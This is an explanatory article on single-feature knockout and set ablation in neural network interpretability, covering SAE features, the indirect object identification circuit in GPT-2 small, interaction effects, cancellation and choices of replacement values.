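# Single-feature knockout and set ablation in interpretability

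## Features, ablation and the two ways of removing them

Single-feature knockout and set ablation are two procedures for finding out which internal parts of a neural network cause a given behaviour. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A researcher removes something from the network, runs it again on the same inputs and measures how much the behaviour changes. A single-feature knockout removes only one feature, while a set ablation removes several features at once or a whole component of the network. The effect of removing a set often differs from the sum of the effects of removing its members, which causes much of the difficulty of the subject.

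### What there is to remove

The networks studied are mostly transformers, the architecture behind current large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Activations are the numbers the network computes anew for each input, while its weights stay the same across inputs.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes each token's list of numbers as a residual stream, which is the sum of the token's initial encoding and everything the layers so far have added to it. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result without overwriting what is there, so information persists unless a later layer adds its negative. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means that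 token is more likely to come next.

MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers alternate with attention layers. MLP layers process each token's stream separately, and their units are called neurons. Attention layers move information between tokens. Each attention layer has several heads working in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads' outputs add up. This makes a head easy to remove, since deleting one term from a sum leaves the other terms unchanged. GPT-2 small, an old language model that researchers still use for much of this work, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

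Heads and neurons are convenient units, but they tend to be poor units of meaning, because one head or neuron often takes part in several unrelated jobs. Features are the proposed remedy. If one pictures an activation as an arrow in a space with very many dimensions, a feature is a direction in that space, and its strength is how much of that direction the activation contains. Researchers usually obtain features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that they train to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as follows:

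x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + b + ε

Here x is the activation, vᵢ is the unit vector giving the direction of feature i, fᵢ is the strength of feature i on this input, b is a constant, and ε is the error, the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Training penalises large errors and large strengths, and the penalty on strengths drives most of them to zero. For Pythia-70M, a small open language model, Marks and colleagues trained SAEs with 64 times as many features as x has dimensions. The error still accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in x.

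The error term ε keeps the equation exact, so a researcher can remove a feature without also replacing the activation with an imperfect reconstruction. It also contains computation that no feature in the dictionary captures. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms in the residual stream, they severely disrupted the model. A behaviour may therefore survive the removal of every plausible feature because part of its cause is in ε.

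### Taking features out

The operation itself is short. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, choose a set S of features, subtract strength times direction for each feature in S, and let the later layers run on what is left:

x′ = x − Σ fᵢvᵢ (the sum runs over every feature i in S)

This is a single-feature knockout if S has one member and a set ablation if it has more. Substituting the SAE equation for x shows that x′ keeps every feature outside S at its old strength, along with the constant b and the error ε.

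Two things follow that matter in practice. On an input where a feature has strength zero, removing it does nothing, so a knockout can reveal a feature's effects only on inputs that activate it. And the other features keep their old strengths only at the point of the ablation. Later layers compute from the altered stream, so features further on may weaken, strengthen or switch on for the first time. The measured effect includes all of that. (Subtracting the full strength amounts to setting it to zero; a researcher can also put in an average or a value from another input, and the choice affects the result.)

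Tiwari and colleagues applied the formula to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google, with an SAE of 16,384 features. They instructed the model to answer deceptively when judging factual statements true or false. They then chose 16 features that had large weights in a probe (a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether a statement is true) and to which the model's answer was also sensitive. Removing all 16 together flipped the answer on 13% of statements, compared with 1% for random features. This is good evidence that the 16 affect the answer as a group, but it doesn't show whether all of them contribute or only two or three.

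To ablate an attention head, a researcher replaces its entire output. This is a set ablation of features, because one head's output can contain many feature directions. In the studies of heads below, the unit is the head, so ablating one head counts as a single knockout.

### Measuring the effect

To say that a behaviour "changes", a researcher needs a number for it, the metric Y. A common choice is a logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one. Write Y(none) for the average of the metric over the test inputs with nothing removed, Y(i) for its average with feature i removed, and Y(S) for its average with the whole set S removed. Then:

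- Single effect of i = Y(none) − Y(i)
- Joint effect of S = Y(none) − Y(S)
- Interaction of i and j = joint effect of {i, j} − single effect of i − single effect of j

An effect is positive if the removal weakened the behaviour and negative if it strengthened it. Sign conventions vary between papers. Marks and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their signs are reversed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the definitions given here for attention heads, but applies them to the full list of logits instead of a single number.

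An invented pair of features, A and B, shows how the quantities fit together.

| Removed | Y | Drop from the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | – |
| A | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The single effects are 0.3 and 0.2, and the joint effect is 3.0, so the interaction is 3.0 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 2.5. A researcher who ran only the single knockouts would conclude that both features contribute little. With only the set ablation, they would learn that the pair accounts for three quarters of the logit difference, but not whether that effect comes from A, from B, or from either one when the other is absent.

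Removing B lowers Y by 0.2 in the intact model, but by 2.7 (from 3.7 to 1.0) when A is already gone. The difference between these two effects is again 2.5, so the interaction measures how much the importance of one feature depends on the presence of the other. It is zero when the effects simply add, and it can be negative. If the joint effect had been 0.3, the interaction would have been −0.2, because removing B after A would have had no further effect. This happens when B influences the answer only through A. Larger sets add terms for interactions among three or more features.

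### The indirect object task

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 small complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right next word is the indirect object, "Mary". They measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 examples, this difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to the correct name being about 35 times as probable as the other, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

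A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues traced something close to this procedure through a circuit (a subset of the model's parts that together produce a behaviour) of 26 attention heads. Early on, duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already occurred. Induction heads do the same by a different route, using previous-token heads, which copy information about each token to the token after it. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John, not the set S above) pass this information on, which steers the three name movers away from "John". The name movers attend to the remaining name, meaning they draw their information mainly from it, and copy it to the output.

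Two negative name movers lower the score of the right name. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the loss from confident mistakes, but they did not test this. Removing a negative name mover can raise the metric, so these heads are the standard example of a negative single effect.

Wang and colleagues found the remaining group, the backup name movers, through a set ablation. They knocked out all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any copies, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which do not normally carry the name to the output, had taken over, and Wang and colleagues picked out the eight with the largest direct influence.

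Researchers still use IOI, now to study SAE features as well as heads. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) audits SAE features in the same model on the same task and reports an accuracy of 79.7%, far below the 99.3% reported by Wang and colleagues. The gap is probably due to different definitions of success. Wang and colleagues check only whether the model ranks "Mary" above "John", so the two figures should not be compared directly.

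### History

The method is older than neural networks. Geneticists disable a gene and compare the altered organism with a normal one, and the word "knockout" comes from genetics. Neuroscientists damage or remove brain tissue and test what the animal can no longer do. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) explicitly takes its approach from neuroscience. One precedent it cites is the removal of the cochlea in newborn cats to study how hearing with two ears develops.

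Work on artificial networks had begun earlier, with single units. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) describes both clamping one unit to a fixed value and clamping larger and larger sets to see how fast accuracy falls. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found individual units in image classifiers that mattered for particular classes, even where their advantage over random directions in overall accuracy was small.

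Meyes and colleagues studied a tiny network that recognises handwritten digits and has 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing one of these units reduced accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another reduced it by 1.4. They then removed units in pairs, and some pairs did more damage than the two single removals added together, a positive interaction in the terms used above. For one pair, the network classified more than half of the sixes correctly after either unit was removed alone but misclassified them after both were removed. Meyes and colleagues interpreted this as redundancy, meaning that the two units held the same information.

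Head-by-head ablation dates from the same year. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) set the output of one attention head at a time to zero in a translation model. Of the 96 heads in the encoder (the half that processes the source sentence), only 8 made a statistically significant difference, and for half of those the translations improved. They described a head without effect as "redundant given the rest of the model". The qualification matters because many heads that could be removed individually could not all be removed together. When Michel and colleagues removed heads cumulatively across the whole translation model, about 20% could go without noticeable harm, and after that quality dropped sharply.

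Olsson, Elhage and colleagues applied the method at a much larger scale in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), running more than 50,000 head ablations on 34 transformers at various stages of training. They warned that each ablation measures only a marginal effect, so it may miss the importance of heads with similar functions. Wang and colleagues published the IOI circuit later that year.

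By 2024, researchers had shifted from ablating attention heads to ablating SAE features. Marks and colleagues treated features and error terms as parts of the model and searched for the ones behind subject–verb agreement. They mostly estimated the effect of each ablation from gradients instead of running it. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed for half of it. This comparison somewhat favors features because, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, an error term is a whole vector and can hold far more information than one neuron.

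Recent work often uses both procedures on the same model. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) reports a sweep that removed 448 attention heads one at a time, in a model that tends to pick an answer by its name when the description points to another. The ten heads with the largest single effects held 29% of the summed positive effect, and the top twenty held 44%, so no small group dominated. A second experiment removed growing sets of the top-ranked heads, with random heads for comparison. The sweep tests whether a head matters while the others run, as a single-feature knockout does for a feature. The cumulative removal, like any set ablation, tests whether a group matters as a whole. Removing either of the invented features A and B alone has little effect, but removing both has a large effect, and the two results are compatible.

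## What the ablation of a whole set can hide

As the example of features A and B showed, single knockouts can miss a cause that a set ablation finds. A set ablation can also miss causes that single knockouts find. Suppose a researcher tests five features, and the metric Y is 4.0 in the intact model.

| Feature removed | Y | Single effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | +1.2 |
| 2 | 4.9 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 3.9 | +0.1 |
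| 4 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0 |

If the effects add, removing all five features has a joint effect of 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.1 + 0 + 0 = 0.4, and Y falls from 4.0 to 3.6. A researcher who ran only the set ablation would see a loss of one tenth and might well drop the whole set. They would miss feature 1, which accounts for nearly a third of the logit difference, and feature 2, which lowers it almost as strongly. Five features with effects of 0.08 each would also have a joint effect of 0.4.

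The basic reason to knock out features one at a time is that ablating a set gives only their joint effect, and very different sets of single effects can add up to the same number. A set ablation can mislead in several ways. Opposite effects can cancel, one active feature can make a whole group look important, the removal can damage the model in general, and the metric can be too coarse to show a change.

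### Opposite effects

Cancellation requires parts with negative single effects, and the IOI circuit contains some. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) paired 1,000 IOI prompts with versions in which no name occurs twice. They ablated attention heads by replacing their outputs with the values from the second prompt. Removing the two negative name movers one at a time raised the logit difference, by 1.25 for head 7 of layer 10 and by 0.83 for head 10 of layer 11. Layer 10 also contains a name mover, head 0. Ablating all the attention heads in layer 10 together therefore removes both a head that raises the correct name's logit and one that lowers it, and shows only the net effect.

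Cancellation tends to hide more as the set grows. If k features have effects of equal size e, each as likely to be negative as positive, the sizes add up to k × e, but the joint effect is typically only about √k × e (still assuming that effects add). For 100 features with effects of 0.1, the sizes total 10 and the joint effect is around 1. Real sets are seldom this random, because researchers choose them for a reason. Researchers can avoid most of the cancellation by including only features with positive single effects, but they first have to run the single knockouts or estimate their effects.

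A probe for tool use gives a small example with SAE features. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, studied language models that work as agents, meaning that they can call outside tools such as a data lookup. For GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, they trained a probe to predict from the activations before each step whether the step requires a tool:

p = σ(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ + b)

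Here p is the predicted probability, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, wᵢ is its weight in the probe, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They then set the top-ranked features to zero and ran the probe again on ten test steps.

| Features removed | Average shift in p | Decisions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.236 | 3 of 10 |
| 10 | 0.431 | 4 of 10 |
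| 20 | 0.384 | 4 of 10 |

Removing 20 features moved the probability less than removing 10. The cause is easier to identify here than in a full network because the probe is a weighted sum. Removing feature i changes that sum by wᵢfᵢ, whatever other features are missing. On a given step, the shift can shrink only if features 11 to 20 together move the sum in the opposite direction to the first ten. The averages cover only ten steps, so one or two steps could account for the difference between them. Tatsat and Shater saw no reversal in a second model, Gemma 3 27B, where the average shift rose from 0.031 to 0.058 to 0.146 as they removed 50, 100 and 200 features. They measured only the probe's output, so their results don't show whether the agent would have called the tool.

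### Why removing 144 heads costs less than removing 26

The largest measured reversal of this kind involves attention heads on the IOI task. Vaidvanathan and colleagues removed single heads, as well as the whole set of 26 heads in the circuit, the 118 heads outside it, and all 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

| Heads removed | Drop in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 118 outside the circuit | 1.44 |
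| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

Removing all the heads did less harm than removing the circuit alone. This was true on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual pairs can't explain it. If the effects of the two groups were additive, the effect of removing all the heads would have been 6.19. The interaction is therefore about −2.5.

This happens because the effect of the outside heads changes sign when the circuit is removed. While the circuit is in place, removing these heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help. Once the circuit is gone, removing them raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they push the model towards the wrong name.

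Only attention moves information between tokens. When all 144 heads carry values from a different prompt, nothing about the names in the original sentence can reach the last token, so the model should have little reason to favour either name and the logit difference should be close to zero. This fits the measurements, since removing all the heads lowers the logit difference by roughly 3.56, the average that Wang and colleagues measured in the intact model. Removing only the circuit lowers it by more than 3.56, so it must fall below zero, which means "John" now scores higher than "Mary". Perhaps the remaining heads favour "John" because it occurs twice in the sentence and nothing is left to suppress it.

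The effect of ablating a whole set is not an upper limit on the effect of ablating part of it. If removing a whole layer causes a modest loss, removing only some of its heads could still cause a larger one.

The result is weaker as an argument for single knockouts, because both of the conflicting numbers come from set ablations. The harmful effect of the heads outside the circuit appears only after the circuit is removed, and a single knockout in the intact model never creates that condition. The comparison shows that a joint effect depends heavily on which heads are in the set, and a list of 144 single effects would not have predicted the reversal.

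### Idle members

Suppose that only one feature in a set of ten affects the behaviour. Ablating the whole set then has the same effect as ablating that feature alone, and adding more idle features to the set does not change the result. The statement "these ten features cause the behaviour" is then true of the set as a whole, even though nine of the features have no effect.

A study of IOI with SAE features shows how easily this can happen. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, at the last token of the prompt in layer 9. The prompts used 16 names. For each name, at least one feature was strong when that name was the right answer and weak when it was the name to avoid. Munigety removed ten of these name features one at a time. On prompts whose answer was the feature's own name, the logit difference fell by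 about 0.67 on average, and other prompts hardly changed. (A later part of the study gives 0.89 for this average, so its exact size is uncertain.)

If we removed all ten name features and tested only on sentences whose answer is "Mary", the logit difference would fall and all ten would look jointly responsible. Going by the single knockouts, however, nearly all of the fall would come from the Mary feature. The other nine would be in the set because they matter in other sentences.

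Features with little or no effect get into a set because researchers usually choose its members by something other than effect. In Munigety's experiment, the obvious criterion would be selectivity, the ratio of a feature's strength when its name is the answer to its strength when its name is the one to avoid. The features for Sid and Eve had the highest ratios of the ten, 322 and 165, but the smallest effects, 0.34 and 0.30, so a set chosen by selectivity would have included the two weakest features first. The features for Jane and Tom had ratios of only 19 and 10 but effects above 1. The correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. With only ten features this could be chance, but there is no sign that the most selective features have the largest effects.

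### Damage to everything

Removing enough of a network will spoil any behaviour, so a large drop in performance after a set ablation may mean only that the model needs the removed parts for almost everything. Researchers usually guard against this by also removing a random set of the same size. If that does much less damage, the number of parts removed doesn't explain the drop, but the chosen parts may still be important to every task.

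Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this directly on five language models and six tasks, including addition, IOI and multiple-choice science questions. They scored the parts of each model with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate effects without ablating every part separately. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that scored in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples. They then set the whole circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Write D(A, B) for the drop in accuracy on task A after removing the circuit found for task B. Their measure of specificity is:

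gap(A) = D(A, A) − the average of D(A, B) over the five other tasks B

A gap near zero means that removing another task's circuit hurts performance on task A about as much as removing task A's own circuit.

| Unit | Gap with EAP-IG | Gap with RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP layers had almost no specificity, yet they would have passed the usual test, because on most tasks removing them did more damage than removing random parts of the same number and kind. Their specificity was probably low because circuits for different tasks share most of their parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Each MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so zeroing a layer removes a great deal that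 has nothing to do with the task under study.

Li and Subramani also tested removing the components that two tasks' circuits share separately from those found in only one of the circuits. For this test, they kept only components that appeared in the circuit of every example. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. For IOI and two other tasks, removing the components found only in the task's own circuit did little more damage than removing random ones, so these circuits also included components that contributed little. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

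The size of the unit seems to matter more than whether one removes units singly or together. The neuron circuits in the table were also sets, and Li and Subramani removed each one whole. SAE features gave similar results to neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy for sets of features and 29.7% for neurons, with no gap for heads and layers. However, there are hundreds of times more neurons than heads and layers, and the neuron circuits also made up a much smaller fraction of the model, which by itself should reduce the damage to other tasks.

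Finer units also gave poorer coverage of individual examples. With EAP-IG, the task's circuit of heads and layers typically covered 88.6% of the parts that mattered on an example, while the neuron circuit covered only 3.9%. A specific set of neurons may thus leave out most of what the model uses on any particular input. On IOI, removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged, so the average gap of nearly 30 points hides at least one task where the method found nothing of consequence.

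### Metrics that do not move

Accuracy counts an answer as right or wrong and does not measure the margin. On an IOI prompt with a logit difference of 3.7, an ablation can reduce the difference by 3.6 without changing accuracy. This partly explains why set ablations appear harmless. In the tool-use probe, removing 20 features flipped the same number of decisions as removing 10, and only the probabilities differed.

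Munigety also removed the name features cumulatively, starting with the most selective, and tested the model on a mixture of names.

| Features removed | Average logit difference | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 3 | 3.54 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

With all fifteen features removed, the model still gave the right answer on 98.4% of the prompts. Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the behaviour without being necessary for it, and that the network has redundant pathways for the task. The first conclusion follows from the data, since the model can choose the right name without the fifteen features.

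The evidence for redundancy is weaker, because a simpler explanation accounts for much of the table. Each name feature matters only on the prompts for its own name, and the ten most selective features belong to ten different names out of 16. If each feature kept its full effect of 0.67 on its own prompts and had none elsewhere, and if all names were equally common, the average over all prompts would fall by 10/16 × 0.67 ≈ 0.42. The measured fall is 3.71 − 3.32 = 0.39. The average fall is small because most of the removed features were irrelevant to any given prompt, so compensation by other pathways isn't needed to explain it.

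The last five features fit this explanation less well. If they belonged to five other names and were as strong as the first ten, the drop should have reached about 0.63, but it stayed at 0.38. They may be second features for names already covered, they may have no effect, or redundancy may play a part. One could find out by removing all fifteen and reporting the drop for each name separately. If the drop on "Mary" prompts were about the same as after removing the Mary feature alone, dilution would explain the result.

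A continuous metric such as the logit difference shows losses that are too small to change the answer, and reporting it for the relevant group of prompts stops other prompts from diluting those losses. Neither step requires single knockouts, but a single knockout makes the relevant prompts easier to identify because the researcher can look at where that one feature is active. Fifteen features with different roles may have no single group of prompts on which they all matter.

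### Whole components and single features in cell models

Research on two biological models appears to offer a direct comparison between coarse and fine ablations. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on measurements of gene activity in tens of millions of individual cells, with genes in place of words. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) contrasts its results with those of a companion study, which removed entire attention heads and MLP layers and, according to Kendiukhov's summary, found no effect on behaviour.

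Kendiukhov instead removed single SAE features from the residual stream of Geneformer at layer 11. He chose 50 features that biological databases linked to known groups of genes, such as those involved in cell differentiation. For each feature he set the strength to zero, ran the remaining layers on 200 cells and compared two changes in the logits:

specificity = size of the change at the feature's own genes ÷ size of the change at all other genes

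The median score was 2.36. Thirty of the 50 features scored above 2, and six scored above 10. The highest score was 114.5, for a feature linked to the negative regulation of cell differentiation. On average, the logits fell by 0.116 at a feature's own genes and by 0.005 elsewhere.

Kendiukhov concludes that the model's biological computations lie in directions of the residual stream rather than in particular heads or layers. This may be right, but the comparison can't establish it, because the component and feature ablations differed in both the unit removed and the measure used. The component ablations were measured by their effect on behaviour, and the feature ablations by a difference between two groups of genes. A small but well-targeted change could register on the second measure but not the first. To separate the effect of the unit from that of the measure, one would have to remove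 a whole head and calculate the same ratio for it as for the features.

The location of the ablation also changed. Many heads and MLP layers can jointly produce a feature in the residual stream. Removing one head would then leave most of the feature intact, while removing the feature deletes all of it at that point in the network. Ablating a head can therefore show no effect when ablating a feature shows a strong one, even if nothing cancels inside any head.

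The ratio should also be read with care. It becomes very large when the change at other genes is close to zero, which is why the mean, 8.98, is so far above the median. If the calculation averages the changes at other genes before taking the absolute value, rises and falls can cancel out and make the feature look more specific than it is. Kendiukhov also picked richly annotated features, so the median doesn't describe the dictionary as a whole.

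The second model, scGPT, gave a quite different result. At layer 7, the median specificity of 50 features was 0.98, and none reached 2. On this measure, removing a feature typically affected its own genes no more than other genes. Kendiukhov attributes this to the inputs. scGPT expects a measured level of activity for each gene, but the extraction step had not preserved the original levels, so he entered 1.0 for every gene. This explanation is plausible, and repeating the test with real levels would check it. Until then, the finding that single features succeed where whole components fail rests on one model.

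### What removing the set can show

Set ablation remains the direct way to test whether a proposed group of features matters. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), the groups consist of features that recur across in-context learning tasks, in which a model has to learn a rule from the prompt. One task assigns labels at random to pairs of trigger words, so knowing the language doesn't help. For example, if "produce" and "smell" together stand for "find", the model should answer "find" whenever both appear among unrelated words in a list.

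Hoang and colleagues used three types of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each task, they selected the features that were active at the last token on at least 90% of the prompts, with a further condition to exclude features tied to particular sets of examples. With the TopK SAE, nine of about 65,000 features met these criteria for the word-label task. They removed all nine at the last token, kept the SAE's error term, and tested the model on prompts it had originally answered correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. Accuracy averaged 93.6% in 20 control runs in which they removed nine other features of similar frequency and strength.

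This strong result avoids several of the problems described above. Removing nine comparably active control features lowered accuracy by about six percentage points, so ordinary damage explains only a small part of the fall. The chosen features were active on nearly every prompt, which limits dilution. Accuracy is a coarse measure, but it still fell a lot. Removing the chosen features did more harm than removing the controls in all twelve combinations of task and SAE type, although the margin varied. At the low end, removing five ReLU SAE features on a copying task left accuracy at 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the controls.

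The controls do not test whether the nine features matter specifically for this task. Four of the nine are probably also among the five that Hoang and colleagues found for copying, since the reported overlap between the two sets is 0.40 (4 shared features out of 10 distinct features across both sets). Removing those five reduced copying accuracy to 65.1%. The shared features may support something that many in-context tasks need, rather than something specific to word labels.

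In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) trained a classifier to recognise actions in video from SAE features. Setting the ten features with the largest weights to zero reduced its accuracy by 9.3 percentage points, while zeroing ten random features did not reduce it. As with the tool-use probe, the ablation tested what the classifier depends on and did not test the video model itself.

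Hoang and colleagues state that their result does not show that every selected feature is individually necessary. The fall to 18.4% could have very different explanations. One feature may account for almost all of it, while the other eight are merely active at the same time. All nine may contribute a little, with the answer changing once their total loss exceeds the margin. Or some may be backups for others, as with features A and B. Knocking out each of the nine features separately would immediately identify the first case, but it would be harder to distinguish the other two this way.

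Single knockouts of these features would also need a carefully chosen metric. When Hoang and colleagues removed one feature at a time and compared the changes in the logits, few features had the same effect on every prompt. For features from the in-context tasks, the changes mostly pointed in many unrelated directions. That makes sense for a feature that helps to copy a word, because the word is different each time. Such a feature could appear to do nothing on average if the metric were the logit of one fixed word. Measuring the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one for each prompt would keep the effects comparable.

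## Choosing what to remove, where, and what to put in its place

Before knocking out Hoang and colleagues' nine features one at a time, a researcher would have to decide which unit to remove, what value to put in its place, which tokens and layers to change, how to treat the SAE's error term, and which metric to use. Each choice changes what the knockouts measure, and a poor choice can often be recognised from the results.

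### Heads, neurons or SAE features

The kinds of unit differ greatly in number. Li and Subramani count them in Gemma-2-2B, using one SAE of about 16,000 features for each of its 26 layers.

| Unit | Number in Gemma-2-2B | In its favour | Sign of a poor fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLP layers | 234 | Few enough to test them all | Removal harms unrelated tasks just as much |
| MLP neurons | 239,616 | Part of the model itself, with no error term | Every single effect is tiny |
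| SAE features | 425,984 | Fewer units per behaviour | Results change with the SAE |

Removing attention heads is useful for studying how information moves between tokens. To study meaning, researchers usually choose between removing neurons and removing features. In Gemma-2-2B, removing a task's set of features did about as much damage as removing its set of neurons, though the sets averaged 226 features and 2,242 neurons. Each feature should therefore contribute more to the behaviour than each neuron does, which makes the effect of removing a single feature easier to detect.

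The drawback is that features depend on the SAE as well as on the model. In an informal test published in 2026, an independent researcher trained three SAEs, differing only in random seed, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each contained a feature for the second occurrence of a word, but at a different place in the dictionary. Removing the 50 features most associated with repetition lowered accuracy on a copying task by 10.1, 18.8 or 12.2 percentage points, depending on the SAE. Larger SAEs also tend to split one feature into several narrower ones. Knocking out one of these leaves the others active, so a weak effect may only reflect the size of the dictionary.

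Features can also be so narrow that no fixed list fits the whole task. Li and Subramani removed the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts in Gemma-2-2B, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Removing the top-scoring tenth of each prompt's own features instead lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, so its probability fell by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. Munigety's name features in GPT-2 small are consistent with this. However, each prompt's own set contained more than a thousand features, so part of the fall may be general damage.

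### The dispute over neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because neurons seemed too mixed to interpret. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to spread this view, but in October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence.

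According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V-shaped contour, because it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. He believes most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron adds related meanings to its original one. One language neuron responded to "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

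Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, and that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The neurons are the same, so the increase must come from better tools, a different standard of what counts as one meaning, or both.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look mixed to him. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Hindustan Times also reports a worry that one may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that one understands all of it. A neuron with a harmless meaning could contribute to something harmful when it fires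 together with another. In a knockout experiment, that would appear as an interaction between the two neurons, which a list of the effects of removing each neuron alone does not include.

The dispute has limited bearing on the choice of unit, because a single knockout doesn't require a neuron to have only one meaning. On a picture of a car, zeroing the cat-and-car neuron removes whatever it contributes to recognising the car, and its response to cats doesn't affect the result. The knockout works best when one job depends mostly on one neuron, which Cammarata's percentages don't measure. A hundred neurons could each have the same single job, and removing any one of them would then change very little.

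*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion paper (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. The researchers tested sparsity with a very large set ablation, keeping only the most strongly activated neurons in each layer on each token and setting the rest to zero. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by just 2.9%.

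In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons rose, and the largest model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. The post has had hardly any outside scrutiny, and average loss is a poor guide to any one behaviour. If the trend holds, researchers knocking out neurons in larger models will have more active candidates to test, and each may have a smaller effect. Neurons are still the obvious choice where no good SAE exists.

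### The replacement value

A researcher who removes a part has to put something in its place. Suppose a head adds 4 to a later feature's strength on every prompt with a repeated word, and 1 on every other prompt.

| Replacement for the head's output | Its contribution afterwards | Fall on a prompt with a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 4 |
| Mean over prompts with a repeat | 4 | 0 |
| Mean over an equal mixture | 2.5 | 1.5 |
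| Value from a prompt without a repeat | 1 | 3 |

Setting a head's output to zero removes everything the head contributes, including the part that is the same for every prompt. The later layers probably never received an output of exactly zero from the head during training, so some of the measured effect may come from how they respond to an unfamiliar input.

Replacing a head's output with its mean over a reference set keeps whatever the prompts in the set have in common and removes only the differences between them. The mean is usually closer to the head's normal output than zero is, but it can still be a blend that no real prompt produces, such as an average over sixteen names.

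A value from another prompt is an output that the head really does produce. It brings its own information with it, however. If the other prompt points to "John", the ablation removes support for "Mary" and adds support for "John", and the logit difference shows both at once. (Li and Subramani also mention optimal ablation, which uses whatever constant keeps the model's loss lowest.)

Zero is a much more natural replacement value for SAE features than for attention heads, because most features are inactive on most tokens. Replacing a feature's activation with its mean would weakly activate it on tokens where it is normally off. But for features that are active on almost every token, a mean or a value from another prompt is worth trying.

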